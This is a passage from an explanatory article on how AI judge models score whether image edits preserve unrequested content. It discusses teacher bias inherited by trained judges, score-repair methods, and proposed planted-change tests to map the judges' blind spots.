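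Listing differences first has less direct support, since Zhao and colleagues didn't publish a comparison without the list. Scoring preservation separately from instruction following matters because a judge trained only on instruction-following labels isn't trained to check the background for unrequested changes. According to Long and colleagues, the human labels behind EditReward, an earlier reward model, covered only how well each edit followed the instruction.

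### Inheriting a teacher's blind spot

A judge trained on someone else's scores also learns that scorer's mistakes. Huang, Luo and colleagues tested how much this matters in *R²LR* (2026), using edits that also copy something from a reference picture, such as an object or a style. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 300,000 edits from 0 to 5, and people scored 20,000 of the same edits. The team compared the two sets of scores to estimate which of the model's scores were guesses and whether its other scores were too high or too low. They shifted the biased scores and had the model rescore the most doubtful ones after showing it human-scored examples. Then they trained the same 8B judge twice, once on the raw scores and once on the corrected ones.

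For pairs in which people saw a difference in preservation, the judge trained on raw scores agreed with them 76.3% of the time, and the judge trained on repaired scores agreed 84.0% of the time. Shifting the biased scores alone raised agreement to 83.1%, so the teacher's errors were largely systematic, and the student had learned them. Twenty people rated preservation at 2.6 out of 5 for editors trained with the raw-score judge and 3.9 for those trained with the repaired-score judge.

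This repair works only for errors that people notice. If the raters and the model both miss smoothed skin, comparing the two will not reveal the error.

PreserveReward's score adjustment has a version of the same problem. Suppose that an editor smoothed a face, the reference score is 25 because whoever set it missed the smoothing, and the local teacher detects the smoothing in the close-up. The teacher puts half of its probability on 25 and half on 15. Its expected error is 0.5 × (10 / 25)², or 0.08, which is eight times the limit. The program then cuts the probability of 15 from 50% to about 6%, so the adjusted score barely reflects the smoothing.

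The adjustment still raised accuracy by six points, so the references must usually be better than the unadjusted teachers, at least when judged by what people notice. But 10,000 of the 12,231 training examples come from EditScore's data, whose scores presumably came from GPT-4.1. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, chose where to crop. If it doesn't select the cup at the back of the room, neither teacher gets a close-up of it.

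### Planting changes at known positions

A test with planted changes, like the one described earlier for human raters, can expose misses that the judge and the people share. For a trained judge, it would need a few additions:

- Plant the same change in many positions, including the corners and the edited object itself, and at several strengths. The result is a map of where the judge misses things.
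- Score every copy twice, including the clean ones, because a judge's scores can vary for no reason.
- If the judge can draw boxes or list changes, count a hit only when it marks the right place. For PVC-Judge, offer the clean copy and the altered copy as the two edits, and count a tie or a wrong choice as a miss.
- Give the same pictures to the judge's teacher. If the judge inherited its blind spots, its misses should overlap with the teacher's more than with those of an equally accurate judge trained on other labels.

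Nobody seems to have run such a test on any of these four judges. In the closest study, Huang, Song and Chen altered finished edits or the judge's prompt in 13 ways and measured how much the scores of general models changed. One alteration was a sticker covering at most 4% of the picture. They checked that the requested edit was still intact and treated any remaining change in the scores as bias. That makes sense for instruction following but not for preservation, because a sticker that wasn't in the source image is an unrequested change, and a good judge should mark it down.

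Read that way, their results roughly show what general judges react to. The table shows the average change in the preservation score, which runs from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Sticker | Colour saturation | Nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.95 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.76 | 0.76 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1.64 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o with VIEScore | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

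The sticker changed the scores of four of the five judges by much more than their usual variation. Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores changed almost as much when nothing had changed in the image, so its 1.76 is little evidence that it noticed the sticker. Without the control, it would have looked sensitive. None of the five clearly reacted to the change in saturation. They may have missed it or not counted it as a fault.

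These averages don't show the direction of each movement or how often the judges noticed the sticker, since nobody asked them to point to it. A sticker also looks out of place, unlike most of what an editor does to a face. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) compared plausible edits with absurd ones, using known masks, and found that programs for locating edits did worse on the plausible ones, even when both kinds changed the pixels by nearly the same amount. A fair test should therefore plant plausible changes, such as whiter teeth or a missing cup.

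Planted changes could also supply the training labels. A clean copy by construction preserves more than the same copy with a cup removed, so the label is correct even if no metric, model or rater detects the difference. None of the four groups trained its judge on such pairs.
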